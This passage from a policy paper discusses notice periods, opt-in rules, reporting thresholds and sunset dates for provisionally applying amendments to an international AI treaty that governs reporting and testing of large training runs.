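Both proposals concern withdrawal from an entire agreement that restricts training, so neither applies directly to the provisional application of a reporting rule. A state that stops reporting has no chip clusters to dismantle, so the main reason for twelve months' notice does not apply. The reason for keeping notice as short as four months is also weaker, because reporting does not prevent a developer from keeping up with a rival abroad.

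The notice period for ending provisional application of an amendment should not exceed the one for leaving the treaty. A party can leave the Council of Europe's convention on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends. If ending provisional application required six months' notice, a government could leave the whole convention sooner. Within that limit, three or four months seems reasonable for an AI update. It gives other governments time to react and still lets a state stop applying the amendment fairly soon after its parliament rejects it.

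### Elements of a workable clause

The following recommendations draw on experience with other treaties and on the two AI proposals. They assume a treaty that requires reporting and testing and whose parties meet regularly.

- The original treaty should expressly allow the provisional application of later changes to thresholds, tests and reports. This would give some governments, including the American one, a firmer legal basis for each update.

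- Duties that governments can carry out themselves should apply by opt-out, and duties for companies by opt-in. A government that voted for an update can normally share the information it is free to disclose, so it makes sense to include it unless it refuses. It may need a year to obtain powers over companies, and an early deadline would probably produce precautionary refusals like those under the Energy Charter Treaty.

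- A state that opts in should name the law under which it will enforce the new duty and the authority responsible. This would show the other parties whether the state can compel its developers to report or is relying on their goodwill. It would also make the government check its powers before it promised anything.

- The new threshold should cover training runs that begin after a fixed date, at least two months after the state's declaration. A developer cannot give advance notice of a run that has already started. The clause should also count linked runs together, so that nobody can avoid the threshold by dividing the training into stages.

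- Early reports should contain only basic information, under a duty of confidentiality that continues after a state leaves. States should exchange them on a reciprocal basis, so that no government can collect reports while withholding its own.

- A technical body should be able to lower a reporting threshold temporarily, for up to six months and only once for the same reason. This would cover the period in which governments prepare their declarations. The power should not extend to prohibitions on training, because an official's mistake could then stop lawful work in every member country.

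- A state should be able to leave with three months' notice, or less if the treaty itself allows faster withdrawal. The duty to report and test should continue for any run that began before the notice expired, so that no government can leave just to spare one model.

- Provisional application should end separately for each state when the amendment enters into force for it, and in any case after four years unless the parties extend it. A final date can encourage governments to finish their procedures, as it probably did for some provisional members of the International Seabed Authority. Four years is also long enough for a threshold to become obsolete, so the parties should have to decide whether the update is still worth ratifying or needs to be replaced.
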